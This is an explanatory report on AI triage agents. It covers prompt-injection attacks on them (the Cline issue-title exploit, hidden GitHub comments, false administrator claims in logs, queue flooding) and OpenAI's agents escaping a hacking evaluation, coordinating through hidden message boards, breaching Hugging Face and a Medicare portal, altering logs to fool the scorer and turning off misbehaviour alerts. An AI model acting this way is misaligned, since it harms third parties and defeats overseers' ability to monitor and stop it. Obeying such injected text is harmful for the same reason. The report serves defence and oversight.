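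Reviewers may also be influenced by who sent the report. Zheng and colleagues looked for this in human decisions on HackerOne reports and found 259 pairs of reports that described similar flaws in similar words but had different outcomes. The researcher with the higher reputation score got the better outcome in 60 per cent of the pairs, and the one with the lower score did in 25 per cent. In the rest, the scores were equal. Among reports that a trained classifier had rejected, human reviewers had accepted 59 per cent of those from researchers with a high reputation and 31 per cent of those from researchers with a low one.

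This suggests that reputation sways borderline decisions but doesn't prove it. Researchers with high scores may provide better evidence in videos or attachments, which the text comparison ignored. HackerOne also adds seven points for each report that leads to a fix, so good outcomes raise reputation too.

The different outcomes in one of the study's examples have an innocent explanation. Two researchers each reported that an attacker could trick visitors into clicking on a hidden page. The better-known researcher's report concerned a company's web application, and the company fixed the problem. The other report concerned the website of the software project Kubernetes, and the project's reviewers closed the report because such a click could not change anything sensitive.

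HackerOne already uses reputation in its automated routing. Lee says the company's historical data helps it tell a trusted researcher from a new account backed only by automated tools, and prioritise their reports accordingly. This is a reasonable way to decide which reports to read first when there are too many, and Lee says the company also looks for promising newcomers. Using the same history to decide which reports an agent is allowed to close would be riskier, because newcomers have the least standing to get a closure reversed, and HackerOne deducts five reputation points for a report it considers not applicable and ten for one it considers spam.

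### When customers report the fault

Bounty hunters exaggerate, and Stenberg says they almost never understate a flaw, but customers often do. Customers describe what went wrong for them, usually without logs or a way to reproduce it, and they may blame their own phone or connection. An agent trained to discount alarming language would be guarding against exaggeration, when it needs to catch serious faults that customers understate. The evidence of a serious fault may also be spread over many complaints that each look minor.

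Two cases show how people have missed such signals, though neither involved a triage agent. On 18 September 2025, a firewall upgrade at the Australian phone company Optus stopped many emergency calls from connecting for about 13 hours. People died after calls for help had failed. Ordinary calls still worked, and Optus's alarms did not reveal the fault. Chief executive Stephen Rue later said that a handful of customers had told the company's call centre they couldn't reach the emergency number, but that staff had not escalated these reports as they should have.

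The calls were few but unusually informative, because the customers had noticed a problem that the monitoring had missed. An agent that classified them as "trouble making a call" and suggested restarting the phone would have repeated the error. A customer might have accepted that advice and ended the conversation, and the company would then have recorded the complaint as resolved.

Anthropic received a large number of vague complaints when three overlapping faults made some of its Claude models' answers worse in August and early September 2025. The company's report, *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), explains that each fault produced different symptoms at different rates on different systems, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but staff did not immediately connect them with a routine change in how the company distributed requests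 among its servers. The company's own quality tests had not detected the problem that users were describing. A general complaint that answers have got worse is hard to investigate, and some users make it when nothing has changed.

An agent that judges each complaint separately would struggle with either case. Suppose a phone company normally gets one complaint about failed emergency calls every ten hours, because of faulty handsets and the like. During a network fault it gets two an hour, and there is such a fault in one hour out of 10,000. If complaints arrive independently, the odds of a fault after *n* complaints in an hour are

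prior odds × 20ⁿ × e^−1.9,

where 20 is the ratio of the two complaint rates and 1.9 is the difference between them. One complaint raises the chance of a fault to about 1 in 3,300. Four in the same hour raise it to about 70 per cent. An agent that treats each of the four as a new case will arrive at 1 in 3,300 four times and may close them all.

The agent therefore has to compare each complaint with other recent ones, including those it has already closed, before closing it. This is hard because customers describe the same fault in different words and may contact different departments. Even a perfect grouping by symptom would have split the complaints about Anthropic's faults into several smaller groups. Comparing the total number of complaints with recent changes to the system would have been more useful, since a sudden rise after a change is suspicious however customers describe the problem.

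Some complaints should be investigated before a pattern appears. A single report of a failed emergency call is worth investigating even at 1 in 3,300, because people can die if a fault is missed and a test call takes a minute.

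## Attacks on the triage agent itself

Some people who write to a triage queue are deliberately misleading, unlike customers who understate a fault without meaning to deceive. A triage agent can't avoid them, because its job is to read text from strangers. The model receives its instructions and the item as one stream of text, and it can't reliably distinguish the parts it should follow from the rest.

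An intruder can reach the agent without filing a report. A web server's log records the addresses that visitors request and the user names they try. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that an intruder can therefore put a message to the agent in the same request that carries the attack. On GitHub, someone filing an issue can add a comment that the page doesn't display but an agent receives with the raw text, so the maintainer and the agent read different versions of the same report.

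Attackers' goals depend on who they are. An intruder wants the agent to close the alert about the intrusion or rank it low. Somebody who files a bug report usually wants people to read it, but may also want the agent to use its permissions on their behalf, for example to reveal a password. An attacker can also flood the queue with plausible items to delay a real one, even if the agent ranks most items correctly.

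### The Cline case

Cline is an open-source AI coding tool with about 5 million installations. Its triage agent, built on Claude, read each new GitHub issue and wrote a first response. Security researcher Adnan Khan found a flaw in this setup and describes it in *Clinejection* on his site, adnanthekhan. Rizwan (2026) gives Cline's own account in *Post-mortem*.

- 21 December 2025: Cline's maintainers add the agent. Anyone with a GitHub account can start it by opening an issue.
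- 1 January 2026: Khan reports the flaw through GitHub's private channel and emails Cline's published contact address.
- 8 January: Another researcher has raised the matter in Cline's chat group, and Khan emails one of the developers. He gets no reply.
- 18 January: He messages the chief executive and again gets no reply.
- 31 January to 3 February: Cline's nightly release job fails in an unusual way, which Khan takes as a sign of tampering.
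- 7 February: He emails once more and receives only a ticket number.
- 9 February: He publishes the flaw. Within 30 minutes Cline removes the agent and begins to replace its credentials. It deletes the wrong token for npm, the service that distributes its command-line program, so the exposed token still works.
- 10 February: An anonymous writer tells Khan that they hold working Cline credentials. He forwards the message to Cline.
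- 11 February: Cline replies that it has replaced all its publishing credentials.
- 17 February: Somebody uses the exposed token to publish an unauthorised version of the command-line program, which stays current for about eight hours.

The unauthorised version also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate program that users hadn't asked for. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* cites a count of roughly 4,000 downloads. The harm was small because whoever held the token added a harmless program, but they could have published malicious code instead.

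The agent had far more power than triage needs. Its GitHub permissions only let it read the code and write to issues, but it could run commands on the machine where it worked. An attacker could therefore write an issue title that tricked it into running theirs. Rizwan calls this "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", meaning the ability to run any command. The triage job held none of the credentials for publishing Cline, as Willison (2026) notes, but it shared temporary storage with a job that did. Anyone who controlled the agent could tamper with that storage and reach the credentials. A review of the agent's GitHub permissions alone would have missed this route.

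The other failure was by people at Cline, who left a critical report about the agent unhandled for 39 days. The agent processed public issues, so it played no part in missing this private report. The first signs of tampering came 30 days after Khan's report, so a prompt response would probably have prevented the theft. Cline had another chance when it received the anonymous message, but it had already checked its work on an npm page that showed no active tokens. The page did not list the exposed one. Cline now tests whether an old credential has stopped working, and it is setting deadlines for handling security reports and monitoring the inbox they go to.

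It is unclear who exploited the flaw and whether they used the triage agent to do it. Khan says he tested the attack only on his own copy of the project. He considers the agent the most obvious way in but cannot confirm that the person who tampered with the release job used it. Rizwan explains how an attacker could have obtained the token through the agent but does not show that one did. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says an unknown actor "reportedly" exploited the flaw. The person who tampered with the job, the anonymous writer and the publisher of the unauthorised version may or may not be the same person.

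### What hidden messages ask agents to do

Such attacks seem to be rare. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) reports a search of about 143 million GitHub issues, pull requests (proposed code changes) and comments for hidden text addressed to AI agents. The search found 43 attacks, 17 of them on issue-triage agents. Of all 43 attacks, 19 were attempts to steal secrets such as credentials, 16 to make the agent do some other job for the attacker, and eight to forge the agent's verdict.

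The search covered only text that GitHub hides from readers, so it would have missed an attack in a visible title, like the one that threatened Cline. But some of the 43 may have been tests by security researchers.

Nakibly and Babo describe several forged verdicts in detail. One was meant to convince a triage agent that the issue had already passed review and should go through. Three others were meant to change the labels on somebody else's pull request and conceal the change. None was meant to bury a report, but if the relabeling worked, an attacker could use one item to lower the priority of another, including a report about a flaw they were exploiting.

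When the researchers replayed the attacks offline against five models, one small, fast model complied in 19 per cent of cases, but in none after they removed the hidden comments.

### Persuading an agent to close an alert

Pandey and Bhujang tested whether text in a log could change a model's verdict. They generated artificial logs of attacks, such as attempts to run commands on a database through a web form, and added a message to a field that an attacker could control. GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly small model, then labelled each log, summarised it or recommended a response. The researchers combined four kinds of message, four levels of defence and these three tasks, with 120 attack logs in each combination. The model had no tools, so the attacker could affect only its output.

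Telling the model to ignore its instructions never got an attack labelled harmless. A false claim of authority, such as a note that appeared to come from an administrator, got 68 per cent of attack logs labelled harmless when there was no defence. The model and the kind of log were the same in both cases, so the wording of the message must explain most of the effect.

| Defence | Attacks labelled harmless after a false claim of authority | Average success over all messages and tasks |
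|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 26.6% |
| Marking the log fields as untrusted data | 15% | 17.3% |
| Marking them and removing suspicious phrases | 22% | 13.2% |
| Marking them and limiting the output to fixed choices | 33% | 11.8% |

Summaries were easier to manipulate than labels. With no defence, a message that imitated the end of the log and a final verdict succeeded 96 per cent of the time. The manipulated summaries usually left the attack out, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. They rarely called it "harmless", so a check for that word would have missed nearly all of them. This matters even if the agent never closes anything, because the analyst may read only its summary.

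Newer models are harder to manipulate but still vulnerable to a plausible story. In Canale's simulated network, simple instructions hidden in an alert changed one verdict by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and none by Gemini 4. Canale then had another model play an attacker who wrote an innocent explanation for the activity, saw the verdict and tried again. The explanations that worked sounded legitimate, such as an urgent repair that the operations team had supposedly authorised.

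Flash-Lite had closed 19 of the 46 attacks before the attacker added anything. The attacker got it to close 22 per cent of the rest on the first attempt and 56 per cent within eight attempts, for a total of about 34 of the 46. Gemini 4 had closed four of 28 attacks by itself. It closed 17 per cent of the rest after one attempt, and three more attempts did not increase that share.

The figures for a single attempt are probably the better guide to real intrusions, because intruders can't usually see whether their alert is still in an analyst's queue. But someone who files public bug reports can see the labels and closures, and can keep trying. Instructing the agent to treat all outside text as data doesn't solve the problem. Canale's models had that instruction, and an agent that follows it still has to decide whether to believe a false explanation in the text.

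An attacker might also submit reports meant to shift, over time, what the agent accepts as valid, a threat Elastic lists for its own system. Elastic's agent currently starts each run with the same rules, so such reports should have no lasting effect. That could change if Elastic goes ahead with its plan to feed past decisions back into the agent.

### Flooding the queue

An attacker can delay a critical item by flooding the queue with fakes, even if nobody changes the item's ranking. If the fakes push a team's load to 110 items a day when it can review 100, as in the earlier queueing example, then after a week a new item waits behind about 70 others, a delay of most of a working day. Fakes that the agent closes never reach the reviewers, so the attacker has to write ones that look serious. Language models have made that easy, as the bounty programmes found.

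Attackers can also flood the agent with submissions to run up its owner's costs. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that an extremely long pull request cost the project's owner $0.32 if the model refused the instructions in it and $1.11 if the model complied. A hundred of these would cost the owner between $32 and $111, and the attacker would pay nothing. Most companies could afford that, but if a small project caps its agent's spending, a flood could use up the budget and leave later reports untriaged.

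The damage also depends on how an overloaded system handles events it can't process in time. Canale compared three policies for overloaded detectors. Queuing every event lost no attacks but left the system hours behind. Dropping events lost attacks roughly in proportion to the events dropped. Dropping only one low-value group of logs, 14 per cent of all events, preserved detection. That is sensible for an ordinary overload, but an attacker who knew which logs would be dropped could try to confine their activity to those.

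Neither Canale nor Isbarov and colleagues tested whether a flood of reports could delay a particular item, so there is little evidence of how well this attack would work against a triage team. Limiting the number of reports per account would help, but only until attackers open new accounts, as banned reporters did at curl.

### Why limited permissions don't protect the ranking

An agent with a few read-only tools can't run a stranger's commands, and it can't reveal credentials kept outside the environment where it works. A separate component can carry out only the actions that the owner allows, as in the GitHub and Elastic designs described earlier. If Cline had used these measures and kept the agent's storage separate from the release job, an attacker could have caused little more than a wrong label or a misleading comment.

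Isbarov and colleagues tested such limits in real GitHub workflows, with nine attacks on agents that review proposed code. All nine succeeded without a defence. One defence was a setting that stops GitHub's standard tool for fetching code from leaving a credential on disk. It blocked three attacks and did not affect the agent's normal work. Restricting the agent's tools blocked four attacks, but not the one that ran up costs or the four that tried to make the agent overlook a planted security flaw. Making the agent purely advisory stopped it from merging code by itself, but its reviews were still wrong.

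Those tests concerned code review, not severity. In three of the four attacks on the agent's judgement, the contributor also added a file that the agent loaded as project instructions. An agent that reads only issues would not load such a file. The fourth attack used only the description of the proposed change, much as an attacker would use the text of a bug report.

Permission limits don't stop these attacks because a manipulated ranking requires no forbidden action. A triage agent is supposed to mark some alerts as harmless, so when a cover story persuades it to mark a real threat that way, the separate component receives a valid request. That component can check whether the agent is allowed to close that kind of alert, but not whether the alert is harmless. In Pandey and Bhujang's test, a model limited to fixed choices still picked the wrong one for a third of the attacks that carried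 a false claim of authority.

Filtering the input helps with some attacks. Removing hidden comments takes little effort and is worth doing, although some projects use such comments to coordinate their own agents and would need another method. Isbarov and colleagues blocked all nine attacks by accepting contributions only from trusted authors, but a triage queue can't do that without excluding most of the people whose reports it is meant to collect.

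Checking a cover story against records that the sender can't change is a better defence than having a second agent read the same text, because the same story may convince both agents. If the sender writes in a log entry that the operations team approved a repair, the agent can look for the approval in the company's change records.

An organisation can also restrict which alerts the agent may close. In Canale's experiment, a policy that required high confidence and a risk score below a set limit cut the attacker's success rate from 56 to 30 per cent against Flash-Lite, and from 17 to 8 per cent against Gemini 4. In the complete system, which sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts, the attacker tried to hide seven of the attacks left to Gemini 4 and failed each time. The model closed two of the targeted alerts, but each of those attacks had raised another alert that the attacker couldn't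 write to.

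## Warnings that were not escalated inside AI laboratories

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had been receiving warnings about its agents for more than six weeks. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes the warnings and how staff responded. In that account, people made the triage decisions, so the case shows human errors that a triage agent might avoid or repeat.

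The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. They were supposed to work separately and without open internet access. But since May, agents in training and testing had been leaving notes for one another in an internal service that supplies software packages.

### What staff saw and what they did

| Date | Who noticed, and what | How they treated it | What they missed or didn't pass on |
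|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | OpenAI doesn't say | Leaders handling the July incident did not know about the board |
| 27 June | Responders followed up an alert about scanning inside the research network | As activity from a hacking test that could continue | Agents already had administrator access to the package service |
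| 5 July | Responders investigated an outage and a new alert | As a security incident to contain and repair | Why the agents' communication mattered |
| 17 July | Staff had learned of Hugging Face's announcement that it had been attacked | As a possible risk to OpenAI's own data | The attackers were OpenAI's agents |
| 19–20 July | Responders followed up an alert about unusual account activity | As a security incident, then as the cause of the Hugging Face breach | |

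The May warning was arguably the most serious of the early warnings, because the team saw agents reach the internet when they were supposed to be cut off from it. OpenAI doesn't name the team or say whether anyone considered stopping the training.

On 27 June, responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and discovered that its agents were using the message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Agents had created two administrator accounts the day before, but responders don't seem to have found evidence of this until 5 July, so the on-call staff probably didn't know about the accounts when they gave that advice.

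OpenAI doesn't say who could have stopped the run. The word "advised" suggests that somebody else may have had the final say. The company has since promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, so its staff may not have known who had the final say.

Late on 4 July, the agents overloaded the package service and it failed. Responders opened a security incident the next day, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They treated the problem as a break-in to be repaired. The leaders in charge did not know that the message board existed, although colleagues had seen it in May and again in June. Rebuilding the service wiped the board, a side effect according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

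The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July and blamed an "autonomous AI agent system", according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. Twelve days before that, OpenAI's staff had found that its agents had taken over an internal service.

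Another alert came on 19 July, and OpenAI began to stop the runs about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. The connection with Hugging Face emerged on 20 July, almost by accident. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke stolen credentials that OpenAI had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because the attackers had used them.

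OpenAI's technical report concedes that some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, while its blog post of the same day says they "should" have. "Should" seems right for the May observation and the June alert, but stopping the June run might not have prevented the breach by itself. When OpenAI interrupted its evaluations in July, the agents found a new way out within about a day of the restart. Stopping the run in June would have helped if staff had used the time to investigate why separate agents were cooperating.

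### Would an agent have decided better?

An agent that sorted incoming reports would probably have made no difference in late May, because it can't assess a warning that nobody submits. An agent that read the transcripts of other agents' work might have reported the problem itself. OpenAI already had such monitors, which read a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works). They covered many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the evaluations that led to the breach.

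OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is a good result, but it is weak evidence that the system would catch something new, because OpenAI had used the incident to make its monitors better at recognising the same kinds of behaviour.

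On 27 June, a triage agent would probably have given the same advice as the staff. Scanning a network is suspicious in an office but normal in a hacking test, so an agent told where the alert came from would have had a ready explanation. CORTEX, the research system described earlier, has a subclass for suspicious but expected behaviour. An agent could have done better by running one search to list the service's newest administrator accounts. But the responders could have run that search too, and agents in the tests described above often stopped looking once they had a harmless explanation.

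The closing rule given earlier suggests that the on-call staff needed strong evidence to let the run continue. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites experts who put the computing cost of investigating the breach at $4 million to $15 million. Suppose a day's pause would have cost $40,000 and led staff to the real problem. Even at the $4 million estimate, and without counting the harm to Hugging Face, continuing then made sense only if the chance of a serious breach was below 1 per cent. An agent would have applied that limit only if somebody had given it those costs. If told only to judge whether the scanning was part of the test, it would have answered yes.

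An agent had the best chance of improving on people's judgment in the decision of 5 July. It could have searched every earlier record for the name of the package service and shown the leaders what their colleagues had seen in June, provided those colleagues had written it down somewhere the agent could search. If the May team discussed its observation only in a private chat, an agent without access to that chat would have had no more information than the leaders did. And if the agent had been asked before the restart whether the known flaws had been fixed, it would probably have approved the restart too.

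On 17 July, the staff asked a reasonable question about their own data but apparently did not ask whether the attackers could be their own. To raise that second question, a triage agent would have had to compare a news item about another company with an internal incident that OpenAI had treated as closed. An agent could do this with little effort, but most triage systems keep the two in different queues.

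On 19 July, people needed hours to connect the alert to the test and begin stopping it. Software with permission to pause the runs could have done so in minutes. Pausing harmless runs by mistake would waste computing time, but staff could restart them.

All of this assumes that the agent could keep up with the data. According to The Decoder, four people familiar with OpenAI's procedures told Reuters that staff sometimes struggled with the amount of data from simultaneous evaluations. An agent could read far more of it, which is the best argument for using one here.

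### The delay in telling Australia about Medicare

OpenAI was also slow to tell a victim about a breach it had already discovered. In June, one of its agents broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, while researching medical spending. The agent retrieved non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes what followed, using documents tabled in the Australian parliament. Dates are in Australian time.

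- 19 June: The agent breaks into the portal.
- 12 August: By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, which it found in a review of past training and test runs.
- 10 September: OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public.
- 11 September: The agency's staff read the email in a daily sweep of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
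- 15 September: They confirm the flaw, rate the incident "low" in impact, escalate it and take the portal offline.
- 19 September: The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach.

OpenAI therefore held the information for at least 29 days. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave two reasons at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also said staff saw it as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts.

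A company may naturally want more facts before it warns a victim, and the victim can help to establish them. Services Australia had records that OpenAI lacked and could have helped in August. It confirmed the flaw within four days of reading the email, including a weekend. Kwon agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach by itself. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes his conclusion that "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

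An agent in OpenAI's security team would have sent the notice earlier only if its instructions required one as soon as there was evidence of unauthorised access. Without that rule, it could have kept gathering facts as the staff did. OpenAI has since adopted such a rule for its staff. Kwon told the hearing that the company now notifies affected parties at once and that it told the New South Wales government about a later intrusion within 48 hours. He also credited new real-time monitoring, so the faster notice can't be attributed to the rule alone.

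An agent on the receiving side would have read the email within minutes instead of a day and a half. It would probably also have rated the incident "low". That rating was defensible because the portal held statistics and nobody seemed to have taken patients' data from it. But the case mattered to ministers because an AI company's agent had broken into a government system without anyone telling it to, and the rating did not reflect that. An agent using the same scale would have left this out too, unless a separate rule required it to escalate any report about an AI system acting on its own.

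### When AI systems judge AI conduct

After the breach, OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, to study the agents' behaviour. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they worked at OpenAI for six days in total. They had about 1,300 transcripts, some from agents that had run for days. This was too much for three people to read, so they used AI to do much of the reading.

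GPT-5.6 Sol did much of this analysis, according to Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*. Sol is one of the two models whose agents had attacked Hugging Face, although an unreleased model did most of the damage. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, semi-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation". He pointed out that the agents doing the analysis were about as capable as the ones they were analysing.

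Nobody has reported that Sol covered for its counterparts. A more ordinary danger is that similar models make similar mistakes. Kaddour and colleagues' agents, described earlier, were overconfident about repairs made by their own underlying model. Switching to another supplier's model would only partly solve the problem, because Kim and colleagues found that models from different suppliers share errors.

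A security alert comes from a detection rule, but the fullest record of why an agent acted is the agent's own written reasoning. If an agent writes that a step is authorised, an AI reader may accept this without checking who authorised it. The attacking agents made this mistake with each other. One recognised that running code on Hugging Face's system would be unauthorised and paused. Another, which had no authority to approve anything, posted "GO" on the message board, and the first agent took this as permission and continued.

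Some agents also tried to mislead their assessors. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that investigators found the agents put a large effort into altering the logs of their own actions so that the test's automatic scorer would accept their answers. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors see, and that it found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers. It is therefore essential to keep a copy of the logs that agents cannot write to, but that copy can still contain misleading explanations that the agents gave in the first place.

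An AI analysis can also depend heavily on which records it receives. Greenblatt wrote that the team's understanding of the agents' aims "shifted greatly" near the end, when OpenAI gave them a much more complete dataset. The investigators concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to find the test's answers, which the agents already knew how to produce. A triage agent has to decide much earlier than the investigators did, and with less evidence.

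OpenAI's "auto-review" system uses a second model to check risky actions before they happen. When OpenAI ran preliminary tests on records from the incident, the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript. These were fairly easy to recognise, since the agents often wrote openly that they were attacking a third party. The system may do worse when an agent gives an innocent reason or leaves its reasoning out. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI found its next major model, Astra, revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour in its chain of thought.

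An AI system may recognise misconduct without escalating it. Some agents read the message board, called the activity unethical and refused to take part. But none of the roughly 1,200 agents alerted a human, according to a letter to OpenAI from US congressman Greg Casar (2026), which draws on the published investigations. They may have had no obvious way to do so. An organisation that wants agents to report misconduct needs to give them a channel and test whether they use it.

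An agent may even interfere with the system meant to report on it. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents working on two internal coding tasks had weakened and turned off alerts from a monitor for model misbehaviour. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) reports that the company did not yet have a satisfying explanation. Whatever the reason, a triage agent should not be able to change the rules that determine which alerts about AI agents reach people.

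### OpenAI's new rules for escalation

For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring in all reinforcement learning (training through rewards) and all evaluations that use tools. By November it had extended monitoring to every internal deployment that uses tools, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company expected its new controls to add an average of 20 per cent to the computing cost of some parts of training.

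The monitoring is itself triage by AI. Automatic probes look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity, and reviewer models then examine the model's reasoning and tool use. Investigative agents can read the full transcript and decide whether a person needs to intervene. So OpenAI has to trust AI systems with some decisions about which AI misconduct people see.

Once the monitors detect something concerning, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts page people at any hour, and those people can end the experiment. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Software that stops a run when nobody answers was still in development in August.

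The most valuable change is that, under the new rule, staff need proof that an alert is false before they let a run continue. On 27 June, they let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it, and the alert was correct. But the rule covers only the most severe alerts from the chain-of-thought monitors, and the June warning came from an ordinary security tool. OpenAI is writing a wider framework, whose reasons to escalate include unauthorised coordination between agents and attempts to get around boundaries. The new rules still might not have stopped the run if staff had classed the scanning as a minor security matter.

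Early results are promising. In September, a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. This single case doesn't show how many similar events the monitors missed.

The 30-minute deadline will be harder to keep if alerts become frequent. A responder who needs all that time for each alert can handle 16 in an eight-hour shift. If more arrive, people have to pause runs they haven't examined or find reasons to call the alerts false. Researchers whose experiments keep stopping will also press for fewer alerts, much as security teams do. OpenAI has not said how many alerts its investigative agents dismiss, or how often people check those dismissals.

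OpenAI also published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* in September, with six reports of unexpected behaviour. Fried and Sabin (2026) note in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was introducing a new internal process for staff to report safety issues. This process could help with a warning like the one in May if staff use it and their reports reach someone who can stop a run.

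Critics mostly object that OpenAI still controls the investigation of its own decisions. Casar complains that the outside researchers could study only the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the May warning. Their task was also to understand the models' behaviour, while OpenAI is reviewing its staff's decisions itself. METR has called for companies to track such incidents systematically and for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups like METR depend on the goodwill of the companies they examine.

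David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and resigned in October, doubts that specific rules are enough. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi quotes his call to look beyond rules and laws to the companies' culture. thezvi goes further and argues that, without a strong safety culture, people determined to get around the rules will succeed. One incident gives this view some support. OpenAI's agents spent about two months using a little-visited German programming wiki as a message board, and OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. If the employees' account is right, the warning reached people with authority, and a faster alert would not have changed their response.

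## Who answers for a wrongly closed item

When people receive a warning and do nothing, others can at least ask them why. It is harder to know whom to ask when an agent dismissed the warning and a person only clicked "approve".

Suppose an online furniture shop buys an agent to triage its vulnerability reports. A researcher correctly reports that changing the number at the end of an order page's web address shows her another customer's name, address and phone number. The agent tries one other number, gets an error page and recommends closing the report. The on-call reviewer approves the closure in a batch of 200 without reading any of them. Three weeks later, a thief uses the flaw to copy the details of 300,000 customers.

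"Who is responsible?" can mean four different things here.

- **Who caused the theft?** The thief did, but so did the programmer who wrote the flaw, the agent and the reviewer, if the theft would not have happened without them. An agent can be a cause in the same way as a faulty brake.
- **Who was responsible for the decision?** This means somebody whom others can fairly blame.
- **Who has to explain it?** Customers, regulators and the board may all want an account. The duty can fall on someone who did nothing wrong, such as a head of security who joined after the theft.
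- **Who has to pay?** The law can make people pay for harm that was not their fault. Employers, for example, usually have to pay for their employees' negligence at work.

Blame has the strictest conditions. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a handbook on AI, lists three: the person helped cause the harm, made their own decision, and knew what they needed to know. Ignorance is no excuse if they had a duty to find out. A driver who causes a crash by running a red light is to blame even if she didn't know the rule.

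### Five candidates

The executive who set the agent's authority accepted that it would sometimes reject a valid report, and she could have paid for more reviewers. In her defence, she never saw this report and relied on what her staff told her about the agent. If they said it was 99 per cent accurate, she may have thought the risk was tiny. But that defence is weak if she never asked how many valid reports it rejected.

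The team that configured the agent let it give up after one failed test and built the button that approves 200 closures at once. They had the best chance of finding the fault before launch. But they may have asked for more time or warned about the button, and even careful testing can miss a weakness in one category of report, as it did at Elastic.

The reviewer was the last person who could have stopped the closure, and he signed off on a check he had not made. But at Elastic's estimate of 30 to 60 minutes per report, 200 reports would take 100 to 200 hours without help, which nobody could have expected him to do in one shift.

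The vendor knows the product better than any buyer does and can see its errors across all of them. It may also have advertised the agent as fit to close reports. But the shop chose how much authority to give the agent, and the vendor could not know how the shop's order pages worked. Camilotti, in *AI Governance in the SOC*, writes that vendors' contracts make the buyer liable, and that most organisations using such tools have no clear answer about who is responsible internally. She says boards think the head of security is responsible, while the head of security thinks the legal department dealt with the matter by reviewing the contract. She gives no figures to support "most", but the claim is easy to believe. Such a contract only divides the cost between the vendor and the shop, and the 300,000 customers never signed it.

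The model's developer is the furthest from the decision. It sold a general tool, and both the vendor and the shop could have tested it on old reports before relying on it. The case against the developer is stronger if it knew that the model tended to treat a failed search as proof of safety and told no one, or if it changed the model without notice after the shop had tested it.

Most of the blame probably belongs to the executive and the team, because they could have changed how every report was handled. The reviewer could only have kept this one from being wrongly closed, either by luck or by refusing to approve the batch.

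### Is there a responsibility gap?

Some philosophers think blaming any of these people would be unfair. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argues from five premises that learning machines can do harm for which nobody is responsible.

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives.
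2. Somebody has control over an ordinary machine. The manual tells the operator what it will do, so the operator answers for it when it works as specified and the manufacturer does when it doesn't.
3. A learning machine changes through experience, and nobody can read what a neural network has learned by looking inside it. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can therefore predict what it will do in a particular case.
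4. People often can't supervise the machine, because it works too fast, has information they lack, or would cost too much to check.
5. Society will not give up such machines, since simpler ones can't do the same work.

It follows that there will be more and more cases in which nobody had enough control to deserve the blame.

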